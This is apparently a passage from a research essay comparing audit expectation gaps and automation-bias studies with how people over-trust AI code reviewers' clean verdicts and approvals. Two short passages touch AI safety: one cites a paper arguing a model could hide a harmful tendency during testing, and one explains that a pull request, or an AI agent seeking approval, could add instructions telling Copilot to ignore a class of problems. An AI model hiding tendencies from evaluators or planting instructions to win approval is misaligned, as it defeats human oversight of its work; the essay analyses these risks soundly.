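The students distinguished the two levels, but their confidence fell only about half as far as the auditors'. With reasonable assurance, the two groups had similar confidence (p = 0.665). With limited assurance, the students were 0.69 points more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040).

Before giving their ratings, the students had to answer questions about the assurance report that made them notice its level of assurance. Anyone who answered wrongly received feedback and had to try again, so inattention can't explain the result. The students knew that they had a limited assurance report and had read that such work is substantially narrower in scope, but they apparently didn't know how much less confidence that should give them. Investors who skim the report, or never open it, may misjudge it even more.

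The size of the gap is uncertain, since the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 1.35 points. The evidence that the gap is larger for limited than for reasonable assurance is weaker still. Bhaskar and colleagues report p = 0.042 from a one-tailed test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.08.

It is also debatable whether the students were the ones who were wrong. Nobody knows how much confidence a limited assurance report deserves, so the researchers used the auditors' answers as a benchmark, which they call descriptive rather than correct. The auditors also imagined that their own firm had done the work, while the students imagined that they were considering an investment.

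Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, tested less knowledgeable readers and found no distinction at all. They recruited people online who had bought shares in the past year but did not trade for a living. Each participant read a fictional drinks company's report on its greenhouse gas emissions, which were either much better or much worse than the industry average. The report came with limited assurance, reasonable assurance or none. Of the 260 people who finished, the researchers kept 153. They excluded most of the others for failing questions about what they had read.

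On a scale from −3 to +3, the average believability of the report was 1.80 with reasonable assurance, 1.77 with limited assurance and 1.77 with none. The difference between limited and reasonable assurance was not statistically significant (p = 0.881).

The two experiments may disagree because of what participants had to notice. Sheldon and Jenkins checked that people understood who had written the accountant's report and what it covered, but not that they had noticed the level of assurance. Earlier research is also divided. In one study that Sheldon and Jenkins cite, shareholders could tell a high level of assurance from a moderate one in three of four versions of the moderate report. Another found no overall effect of the level on readers' confidence.

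### Reports that nobody had checked

Sheldon and Jenkins also asked the 67 participants who had seen no assurance report how much verification they thought the emissions figures had received. Although the materials had not mentioned any verification, 62 thought there had been some, and 52 thought there had been at least a moderate amount.

The question may have encouraged this answer by asking about "the extent to which" the figures had been verified. But in a 2012 study involving real annual reports, many professional and amateur US investors similarly believed that auditors had checked information outside the financial statements when they hadn't.

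If readers assume that someone has checked a document, a clean report only confirms what they already believed. This could explain why assurance made so little difference to believability. It would also mean that readers don't take a missing report as a warning. For example, Copilot used to leave very large pull requests unreviewed, and some programmers may have taken the lack of comments for a clean review. Sheldon and Jenkins suggest that companies might have to state explicitly when a report has no assurance, and the same rule would suit software that skips a review.

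### Wording that compares the two levels

Only limited assurance reports have to compare the assurance they give with the other level, reasonable assurance. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested whether these comparisons help readers. They varied the level of assurance and whether the report compared it with the other level, and they measured each participant's knowledge of assurance.

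Readers couldn't tell the two kinds of report apart when neither contained a comparison of them. When only the limited assurance report contained one, as under the current rules, only the better-informed readers could tell them apart. When both reports contained one, both groups of readers could.

This result makes sense because a novice who reads only "in our opinion, the figures are fairly stated" cannot tell that this is the stronger of two possible verdicts without seeing the other one. A company that offers both a quick AI scan and a thorough one could therefore name the other option under each clean verdict. If only the quick scan carried a caveat, novices might not realise that the thorough scan offered more.

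Readers may not find a report more believable when it states a higher level of assurance. Sheldon and Jenkins's participants found the drinks company's good news more believable with limited assurance (2.08) than with none (1.44), while reasonable assurance (1.65) made no significant difference. The researchers warn that companies could buy the cheaper level to manage impressions. But the groups were small, with only 18 people in one of them, and the gap between limited and reasonable assurance was not significant, so it may be due to chance. In another study they cite, financial analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance than one with none.

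Readers may also miss the difference between the two levels when one report gives both. *User Perceptions of CSR Disclosure Credibility with Reasonable, Limited and Hybrid Assurances* (Sheldon, 2016), the dissertation on which the experiment with 153 readers is based, found that readers generally considered such mixed reports as credible and reliable as reports with a single level. A programmer might likewise form a single overall impression of a mixed AI verdict.

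### Explanations that changed little

Standard-setters have often responded to the expectation gap by making the auditor's report longer. In *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (2012), Gold, Gronewold and Pott gave German auditors and users of financial statements a summary of a company's accounts. Some also received a full auditor's report, which explained the auditor's and management's duties, while others received only the opinion. The researchers found strong evidence of a persistent gap over auditors' responsibilities.

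Since then, auditors have had to describe "key audit matters", the issues that mattered most in a particular audit, such as how a bank valued its riskiest loans. *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision* (Coram and Wang, 2020) tested this addition on nonprofessional readers and found that by itself it had no effect on the expectation gap.

Professionals can struggle with extra information too. An auditor might disclose that errors below $5 million did not count as material. A lower threshold normally means more work, because the auditor has to look for smaller errors. Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020) showed such disclosures to 246 professional investors, with another 91 in two supplementary experiments. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the investors used the thresholds in their decisions, and the investors did not consistently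 connect the threshold with the auditor's effort.

Codex's P0 and P1 labels could cause the same difficulty. A programmer who reads "no P0 or P1 issues found" has accurate information about the review's scope, but will find it hard to use without knowing which bugs fall below P1 and how many of them a typical change contains.

Longer reports can widen the gap. In a British experiment from 1991 that Quick describes, an expanded report raised MBA students' expectations about matters it did not discuss. The researchers suspected a halo effect, in which a report that looks thorough on some points seems thorough on all. In Australia, new wording removed some differences between auditors' and readers' views and created others. But in another British study, an expanded report brought readers' views closer to those of auditors on the issues it addressed.

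These results suggest that an explanation mostly corrects the belief it addresses. A developer who worries that customers will take a clean security scan as proof that the software works should therefore tell them directly that it isn't. A long explanation of how the scanner operates might only make the scan look more impressive.

### Whether familiarity narrows the gap

Bhaskar and colleagues found no significant gap for reasonable assurance, the kind investors have seen in ordinary audits for decades. They cite a 2022 study by Heltzer, McEnroe and Mindak, which suggests that such gaps are narrowing as investors understand audits better. Surveys in the UK also found that the gap narrowed substantially over time, although it widened slightly in New Zealand.

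The professional body ACCA is less optimistic and says the gap doesn't seem to have narrowed since the term was first used. One reason it gives is that public expectations can grow as auditors become able to do more. The disagreement may be partly about different questions, since readers can learn how much to trust a set of accounts and still expect auditors to catch more fraud. Expectations of AI reviewers could rise in the same way, with each new model catching more bugs and its users coming to expect it to catch all of them.

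Formal teaching helps to a limited extent. Several studies found a smaller expectation gap among students who had taken an auditing course. But in Sri Lanka, Kumari, Ajward and Dissabandara found that an advanced course narrowed the gap and a basic one did not. A course in Bangladesh narrowed the gap overall, but its discussion of accounting scandals gave students some new unreasonable expectations. Quick considers education promising but doubts that anyone can educate millions of readers.

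An organisation that uses an AI reviewer has far fewer people to teach, but it can't assume they will learn from use alone. Among bank loan officers in Iran, knowledge of accounting reduced the gap but experience did not. People may learn even less from experience with an AI reviewer, because a programmer doesn't find out which clean verdicts were wrong until the bugs appear, if they ever do.

### The browser padlock

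Web browsers used to show a padlock beside the address of a site with an encrypted connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading or altering data passing between the user and the site. It doesn't establish that the site's operator is honest, and a criminal can set up an encrypted copy of a bank's login page.

In 2023, Google's Chrome team reported that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood the precise meaning of the padlock. That figure depends on how strictly the researchers marked the answers, and some of the other 89% may have been roughly right. But the team considered the misunderstanding dangerous because nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords) also displayed the padlock. In September 2023, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings symbol but continued to mark unencrypted sites as not secure.

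An AI reviewer's clean verdict is more like the browser padlock than an auditor's report. A program issued the padlock automatically, and millions of people saw it every day as a symbol with the explanation a click away. The check behind it was very reliable. People who were misled mistook a correct verdict about the connection for one about the site, so a more accurate check would not have helped them.

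Chrome's solution was to stop reassuring users about something that had become normal and warn them about exceptions instead. An AI reviewer could likewise drop its green tick and issue a warning only when it finds a problem or can't complete a review. That would remove one false signal, but people can also misread silence, as did the readers who assumed that someone had verified an unassured emissions report. The approach would work only if the warnings reliably covered every item the reviewer had skipped.

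### Expectation gaps in AI audits

Writers on AI audits, in which people examine an AI system or the company behind it, already expect the same problem. Brundage and colleagues include the expectation gap in their glossary, giving the example of a public that believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how the gap could arise with AI. Auditors may find a system too complex to assess directly and give assurance only that the company's internal controls work. If the public expects the system to be completely correct and safe, the audit will disappoint them even if the auditors did everything they agreed to do.

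Ema and colleagues use the example of software that helps companies hire. An auditor could check whether it is fair, but fairness has at least two technical meanings. One requires treating individuals alike, while the other compares results for groups such as men and women, and a system may not satisfy both. A rejected applicant who reads that the software passed a fairness audit won't know which meaning the auditor used.

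In other cases, the unrealistic expectation is written into law. *Position* (2026) compares what regulations assume outsiders can verify about an AI model with what their access allows. Most outside evaluators test a model's behaviour. The paper argues that even excellent tests can't show that a model lacks a hidden harmful tendency, because a model that suppresses the tendency during testing can behave exactly like one that doesn't have it. Teaching the public about audits would not close this gap. Legislators would have to ask for less, or evaluators would need other methods, such as examining the model's internal workings.

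The word "audit" may lead readers to expect too much. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on audits of how AI systems fit together with other components. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and most lacked an external, independent auditor. According to the review, they resemble evaluations more than formal audits. A reader who knows the word from finance would reasonably expect independence, so much of the gap between expectation and practice comes from what Porter calls deficient standards.

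Auditors can also fail to ask what their readers want to know. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examined audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA evidence. Some audits presented results without indicating whether they met the laboratory's expectations. None mentioned the needs or perceptions of the laboratory's customers, who have to rely on the software's conclusions.

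### Testing readers of AI verdicts

None of these studies tested readers of an AI reviewer's verdict. The experiments on wording used auditors' reports, which participants read once, in full and with no money at stake. A programmer may see dozens of AI verdicts in a day, many of them only a symbol, and may know the code well enough to form an independent opinion. Programmers could be more sceptical than the MBA students, or too busy to notice the wording.

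The existing experiments would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show programmers the same code change with different messages, such as "no comments" or "no P0 or P1 issues found; tests not run", and ask how likely it is that the change contains a serious bug. Another group would see no message, to test how many assume that a review took place.

Such an experiment could also have a better benchmark than any study of auditors. Bhaskar and colleagues could compare the students only with auditors, but researchers studying an AI reviewer could use changes with known bugs and calculate what share of the cleared ones are defective. If the true share were 5.5% and programmers who saw "no comments" estimated 1%, the researchers would know how overconfident the programmers were.

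## How people act on an automated all-clear

People may not act on a clean verdict in the way their beliefs about it would suggest. A programmer who thinks the reviewer catches everything may still read the code because the team requires it, and one who knows how often it misses problems may skip the reading to meet a deadline. Researchers have therefore also counted how many problems people miss after an automated aid flags nothing.

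### Compliance and reliance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alarm, and reliance means relaxing when it doesn't. A night guard who runs to a door because its sensor has gone off is complying, while one who stays in the office because every sensor is quiet is relying.

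False alarms mostly reduce compliance, because people stop responding to a system that is often wrong. Misses should likewise reduce reliance on an all-clear, but only if people find out about them, and users of an AI reviewer often don't.

Errors of commission and errors of omission are both forms of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated result over other evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes an error of commission as following wrong AI advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. In code review, a developer who rewrites a sound function because the AI called it faulty makes an error of commission, and one who merges a bug because the AI made no comment makes an error of omission.

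A clean verdict mainly encourages people to rely on the reviewer and make errors of omission, in which they miss problems it didn't flag. An explicit "ready to merge" is also advice, so merging a faulty change because of it could also count as an error of commission.

It is sensible to check an automated aid's clean verdicts less closely if it rarely misses anything. If people could never do so, the aid would save them no work.

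Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI omission trust" for taking the absence of an AI alert as reassurance without considering how often the AI misses things. They argue that the resulting harm is hard to see because, if an AI and then a doctor overlook a tumour, the incident record shows only the doctor's oversight. Their paper offers a theory and no new data, but earlier experiments had already measured something very similar.

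### Mammograms that the computer left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had 20 British film readers examine 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, with CAD's marks available. The researchers chose cases on which CAD had done badly. It had marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only other places in 11, and nothing in 9. Nineteen different readers later examined the same films without CAD.

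| What CAD did with the cancer | Missed by readers with CAD | Missed by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 19% | 10% |
| Marked only other places | 47% | 34% |
| Marked nothing | 79% | 54% |

Six senior readers re-examined the cancers that CAD had not marked, knowing where each one was, and from their answers the researchers judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding those six, readers with CAD missed 67% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it missed 46%.

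The comparison is weakened because Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They recruited the group without CAD only after the group with CAD had done surprisingly badly. The readers with CAD also missed more of the cancers that it had marked correctly, where it should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers may simply have been less likely to recall patients.

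The readers had some reason to trust an unmarked film. CAD usually placed about two marks on each case, many of them false alarms, so a case with no marks stood out. All 20 readers had also taken part in an earlier trial, in which CAD missed about three in ten cancers. Nobody told them it would now miss two in three, and some didn't notice. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought CAD's marks were more useful than before. Relying on CAD also had a benefit, since readers who used it wrongly recalled 6% of the healthy women whose films it had left unmarked, compared with 12% for readers without it.

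Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a lack of CAD marks could cause a reader to miss a cancer, either by stopping the search too soon or by noticing something odd and dismissing it because it wasn't marked. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* found some support for the second explanation. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when CAD's cue was wrong, though the same laboratory has not always found this effect. A programmer with a vague doubt about a line of code might similarly drop it because an AI reviewer hadn't flagged the line.

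These results show that multiplying separately measured miss rates can badly underestimate how many cancers will get past both CAD and the reader. Suppose CAD leaves 10% of cancers unmarked and unaided readers miss 20% of all cancers, which is typical of real screening. A manager who multiplied the two rates would expect 2% of cancers to get past both. But the cancers that CAD left unmarked were also harder for people. Unaided readers missed 54% of them, which gives a combined miss rate of 5.4%. Readers who could see that CAD had marked nothing missed 79%, which gives 7.9%. The exact figures depend on the unusual cases in this experiment, but a person who checks an AI's work after seeing its verdict is a weaker second reviewer than the same person working alone.

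### Chest X-rays with false results

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave the same radiologists the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, to avoid comparing unlike groups. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from real AI programs, but one of the researchers had made them up. The researcher labelled four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight from healthy patients "abnormal".

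The researchers also varied what they told the radiologists about record-keeping. In one session they said the AI's results would be deleted, and in two they said the results would stay in the patient's file. In the last session the supposed program also drew a box around anything it called abnormal.

| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a scan when the AI said "abnormal" |
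|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, results kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, results kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A false "normal" therefore made radiologists miss cancers that they had nearly always caught on their own. The increase in misses was statistically significant in all three sessions, but its size is uncertain because the analysis covers only five radiologists and each figure for missed cancers comes from about 20 readings. The 95% interval for the 33.0% figure runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The five radiologists are also co-authors of the paper.

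### Newer experiments in medicine, software and law

Today's aids are much better than the CAD of 2004, but people may still add little to an aid's clean verdict. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a tiny camera, and a doctor looks through thousands of pictures of the gut. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) reports that readers using an AI called SEE-AI missed 18 of 1,550 lesions, while conventional reading missed 211. However, the AI had flagged every lesion that these readers recorded. It missed at most 18 lesions, and the readers found none of those, so its clean verdict on a picture was in effect final.

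*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 29 professional developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, such as duplicated code and logic bugs. They worked alone in a third of the 72 reviews, and in another third they started from a review by GPT-4, which had identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The median developer reported 50% of the problems either way. If developers had found half of the problems independently of GPT-4 and added its findings, they would have reached about 71%.

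The developers seem to have focused on the places GPT-4 had flagged. Those who started from its review commented on 371 different lines between them, while those who worked without it commented on 484. Lines without a GPT-4 comment apparently got less scrutiny, as if GPT-4 had cleared them. A current reviewer would flag more of the problems than GPT-4, which is now an old model, but developers would still be tempted to look only where it had commented.

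*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested what people do when everything appears to have passed. Thirty-six people, mostly with intermediate Python programming skills, each completed six short tasks with an AI coding agent. They had to run the code through automated checks before handing it in, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks did not catch.

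Participants handed in code with the defect still in it in 43 of 71 such tasks (61%). In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They relied on the required checks alone in only six of the 43.

| What happened in the 43 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
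| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the bug, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what the passing checks had not covered.

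Dissanayake and colleagues did not include a group that worked without the checks, so they can't say how many of the missed defects people would have caught without the pass. Experienced programmers appear to take the same shortcut, though. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program one at a time.

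Document review has produced more encouraging results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether debt claims met the requirements for a court to rule against someone who hadn't responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant that cited its sources made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. They generally raised fewer false objections, with no sign that they overlooked more real ones. The citations may be part of the reason, because they let a reviewer check a figure against the cited page, which a clean verdict doesn't allow.

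### The Swedish screening trial

None of these experiments shows that an AI aid does harm overall. Alberdi's and Bernstein's teams chose cases to show what happens when the aid is wrong. *The message matters* summarises the usual finding in CAD research: people miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly and more when it doesn't, so the total number missed depends on how often each happens.

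Suppose a person working alone misses 200 of 1,000 defects, and an AI flags 900 of them. With the AI's help, the person misses 45 of the flagged defects and 60 of the 100 unflagged ones, up from 40 of those 100 when working alone. Total misses fall from 200 to 105, even though the person has become worse at catching defects the AI doesn't flag.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in real use, with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard there. In the other group, an AI highlighted suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score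 of 10. A reassuring score therefore meant that one radiologist read the mammogram instead of two.

The researchers followed the women for two years to find out what the screening had missed. A woman whose cancer is missed goes home with a clean result, and the cancer may be discovered before her next appointment. Doctors call this an interval cancer. Researchers can count these cancers, but there is usually no similar count of the problems that later surface in code an AI reviewer has cleared.

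ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw numbers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. ecancer presents this as a reduction, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

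Most of the rise in recall from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If it had found the same 338 cancers at screening and still had 93 interval cancers, its recall would have been 78.4%. Some of those extra cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening, or never caused harm. Interval cancers are the more relevant measure for someone who receives a clean result, but an imperfect one, since some begin after the screening. ecancer reports estimates that only 20–30% were visible on the earlier mammogram.

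An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Together, these results are strong evidence that an organisation can use an AI's verdict to reduce human checking without making the outcome worse. They don't show that the radiologists avoided relying too much on the AI, because the trial compared two whole procedures, and a good AI can make up for some loss of human attention. The trial also covered only one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

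People can also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI rather than a person. The AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers, so much of the effect may come from second readers overruling those alarms. That would make it evidence about compliance, meaning how people respond to alarms. Accuracy after both readings was 80.8% with the AI and 85.0% with a human first reader.

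### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, some participants searched a mammogram and answered on their own, then saw the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) and confirmed or changed their answer. They missed fewer cancers in total than people who saw the marks from the start, without raising more false alarms. However, they missed more of the cancers that CAD marked correctly (11%, compared with 6% for those who saw the marks immediately), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their answers.

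Asking people to look first may not be enough. Alberdi's readers had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before turning to CAD, but they did not have to commit to an opinion first.

Karraz and Shahin accept that this kind of rule protects against bad recommendations but argue that it can't help when the AI reports nothing, because there is then no decision to interrupt. In their example, a radiologist must write down an independent assessment before viewing the AI's finding, but only when the AI has flagged something. The radiologist could then infer from the request that the AI had found a problem. The rule therefore works only if it applies to every case, including those the AI has cleared.

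The main drawback of having reviewers judge before they see the AI's verdict is that it saves no human reading, whereas the Swedish procedure saved nearly half of it. A software company could require this order for changes to its payment system, but not for every one of thousands of pull requests. Tufano and colleagues similarly suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments, though they didn't test this.

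Making people aware that an AI can err has had mixed results. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection* found that presenting CAD as fallible helped people detect cancers. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Dissanayake's participants knew the checks were incomplete, and most still handed in defective code.

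Feedback about a person's own misses looks more promising than a general warning. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They got better at recognising defects that their checks exposed, though they didn't check more often, and their average confidence barely changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement could be due to practice, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

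A single visible failure had little lasting effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds, an organisation that planted faults to keep its reviewers alert would have to plant them often.

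Training on how to treat an all-clear has to cover the problems a reviewer misses. The readers in Alberdi's study had seen examples where CAD often placed inappropriate marks, which might teach someone to question a mark but not to distrust the absence of one. A company could make the same mistake by training engineers on an AI reviewer's false alarms, which are the easiest examples to collect.

Accountability may even increase errors, depending on what people have to answer for. Bernstein's radiologists made more errors when they thought the AI's results would stay on file. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (33.0% against 26.7%, p = 0.13). The researchers suspect that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels safer because nobody can later point to an ignored warning. The experiment involved no real patients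 or lawsuits, so it can't show how strong this motive is in practice. Deleting the AI's verdicts would be a poor solution for software teams, since they need the records to work out how often the reviewer misses bugs.

Radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers the AI called normal, but only 20.7% when the AI drew boxes on the X-rays it flagged. The X-rays it called normal had no boxes in either case. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes made the flagged X-rays quicker to read and left the radiologists with more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the improvement.

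### From radiologists to engineers and safety staff

Expertise offers only partial protection in both medicine and programming. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a mammography experiment in which an AI sometimes suggested a wrong score for how suspicious a case was. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Dissanayake's study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

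An engineer who doubts a piece of code can settle the question by writing a test, while a radiologist who sees a faint shadow may have to recall the patient. But a radiologist can see the whole image, and an engineer reviewing a large change may understand only part of it. Unaided human review may also be so weak that an all-clear can't make it much worse, as with Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

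Staff who read safety reports have a harder job, because the most important defect may be something the report leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this argument about legal documents written by AI. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it is real, but nothing on the page points to a precedent the AI omitted, so finding it means redoing the research. An expert may know what ought to be there, however. In a 2025 experiment cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

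People may also help least in the cases where an AI most needs it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers made people much more accurate when the AI was right, but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. In those cases, people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. A safety team that sends people only the cases its AI reviewer is uncertain about could have the same problem.

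None of these studies observed safety staff deciding whether to accept an AI's approval of a report, so the effect could be larger or smaller for them than in radiology. But trying to judge the report before seeing the AI's review would take little extra work, because such reports are few and people read them anyway. Before opening the review, each person could list the tests and incidents the report ought to cover, then compare the list with the report. They could then see what was missing even if the AI hadn't noticed it.

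## AI approval in working software teams

Many projects on GitHub require someone other than the author to approve a pull request before it can be merged. Until September 1, 2026, Copilot could only comment, but administrators can now let its approval count toward the required number. In a project that requires one approval, a clean verdict from Copilot can therefore be the only review a change gets.

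### The controls on Copilot's approval

The new permission is off by default. An enterprise can forbid AI approvals or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to the administrators of each repository. They can also limit Copilot to certain file paths, for instance letting it approve edits to documentation but not to payment code. GitHub cancels the approval when someone adds new commits (saved edits), and Copilot reviews the new version automatically only if the team has turned that on.

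These settings control where an approval counts, but they don't stop an author from influencing the review. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot takes a project's custom instructions from the branch under review, not from the branch it will merge into. This lets a team try out new instructions before adopting them, but it also lets a pull request change the criteria Copilot applies to it. An author, or an AI agent working toward an approval, could add a line telling Copilot to ignore a kind of problem. This risk was less serious when a person still had to approve the change.

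As of May 2026, GitHub didn't count a person's approval of a change they had asked Copilot to write, and required another reviewer. Its announcement that Copilot can approve changes mentions no similar restriction on changes Copilot wrote. If Copilot can approve those too, a change that used to need a second person's approval could be merged when the only person who has seen it is the requester, who may not have read it.

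### How other products treat AI approval

Anthropic sells a code reviewer that can't approve code changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes approval as "still a human call", although the company lets a classifier approve its agent's commands in auto mode. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, a review with no findings appears on GitHub as a completed check with a "neutral" result. A review that crashes or times out also ends as neutral, with the error in its title. A team can write software to block merging when the reviewer finds serious bugs, but that software needs to distinguish a failed review from one with no findings.

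CodeRabbit, another AI reviewer, can approve pull requests automatically if a team turns the feature on. It approves a request once it has reviewed the latest commit, the other automated checks pass, the change is within the team's risk limits and the author has dealt with its earlier objections. CodeRabbit itself determines whether new edits resolve those objections, so its approval often follows several rounds of revision. The company tells teams that need human review to enforce it through their code-hosting site's rules.

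GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting an organisation count the AI's approval, require it in addition to human approval, or treat it as advice. It recommends the advisory setting for regulated environments.

### One company's reviews over 28 months

Copilot's new permission is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects, but some evidence comes from a company that had already moved much of its reviewing to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

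| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. But the number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so the median reviewer gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month.

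People did more commented reviews after the change, but the share of pull requests that got one fell because the number of pull requests grew much faster. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. Roughly 65 of those 310 got a human review with a comment, up from 39 of the original 100. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

Reviews with comments didn't get faster either. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with such a review took at least 63 hours to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip this kind of review.

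A person gives a clean verdict by approving a change without comment, and He and colleagues can't tell whether that person read every line or just clicked a button to help a colleague. The company began approving some changes automatically only near the end of the study, so most of the data comes from a period when AI reviewers commented and people decided whether to approve changes.

### What revert rates can and can't reveal

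He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change.

A stable merge rate is weak evidence that reviewers are catching bad code, because a project with lenient reviewers will merge plenty of it. Reverts are more informative, since they happen after the merge. If AI reviewers had started to pass many changes that immediately broke the product, developers would probably have had to revert more of them.

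But a defect leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Suppose 10% of merged changes have a defect and developers revert one in five of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If weaker review doubled the share of defective changes to 20%, but developers asked an AI agent to patch most defects and reverted only one in ten, the revert rate would still be 2%. Undiscovered security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain don't affect the rate.

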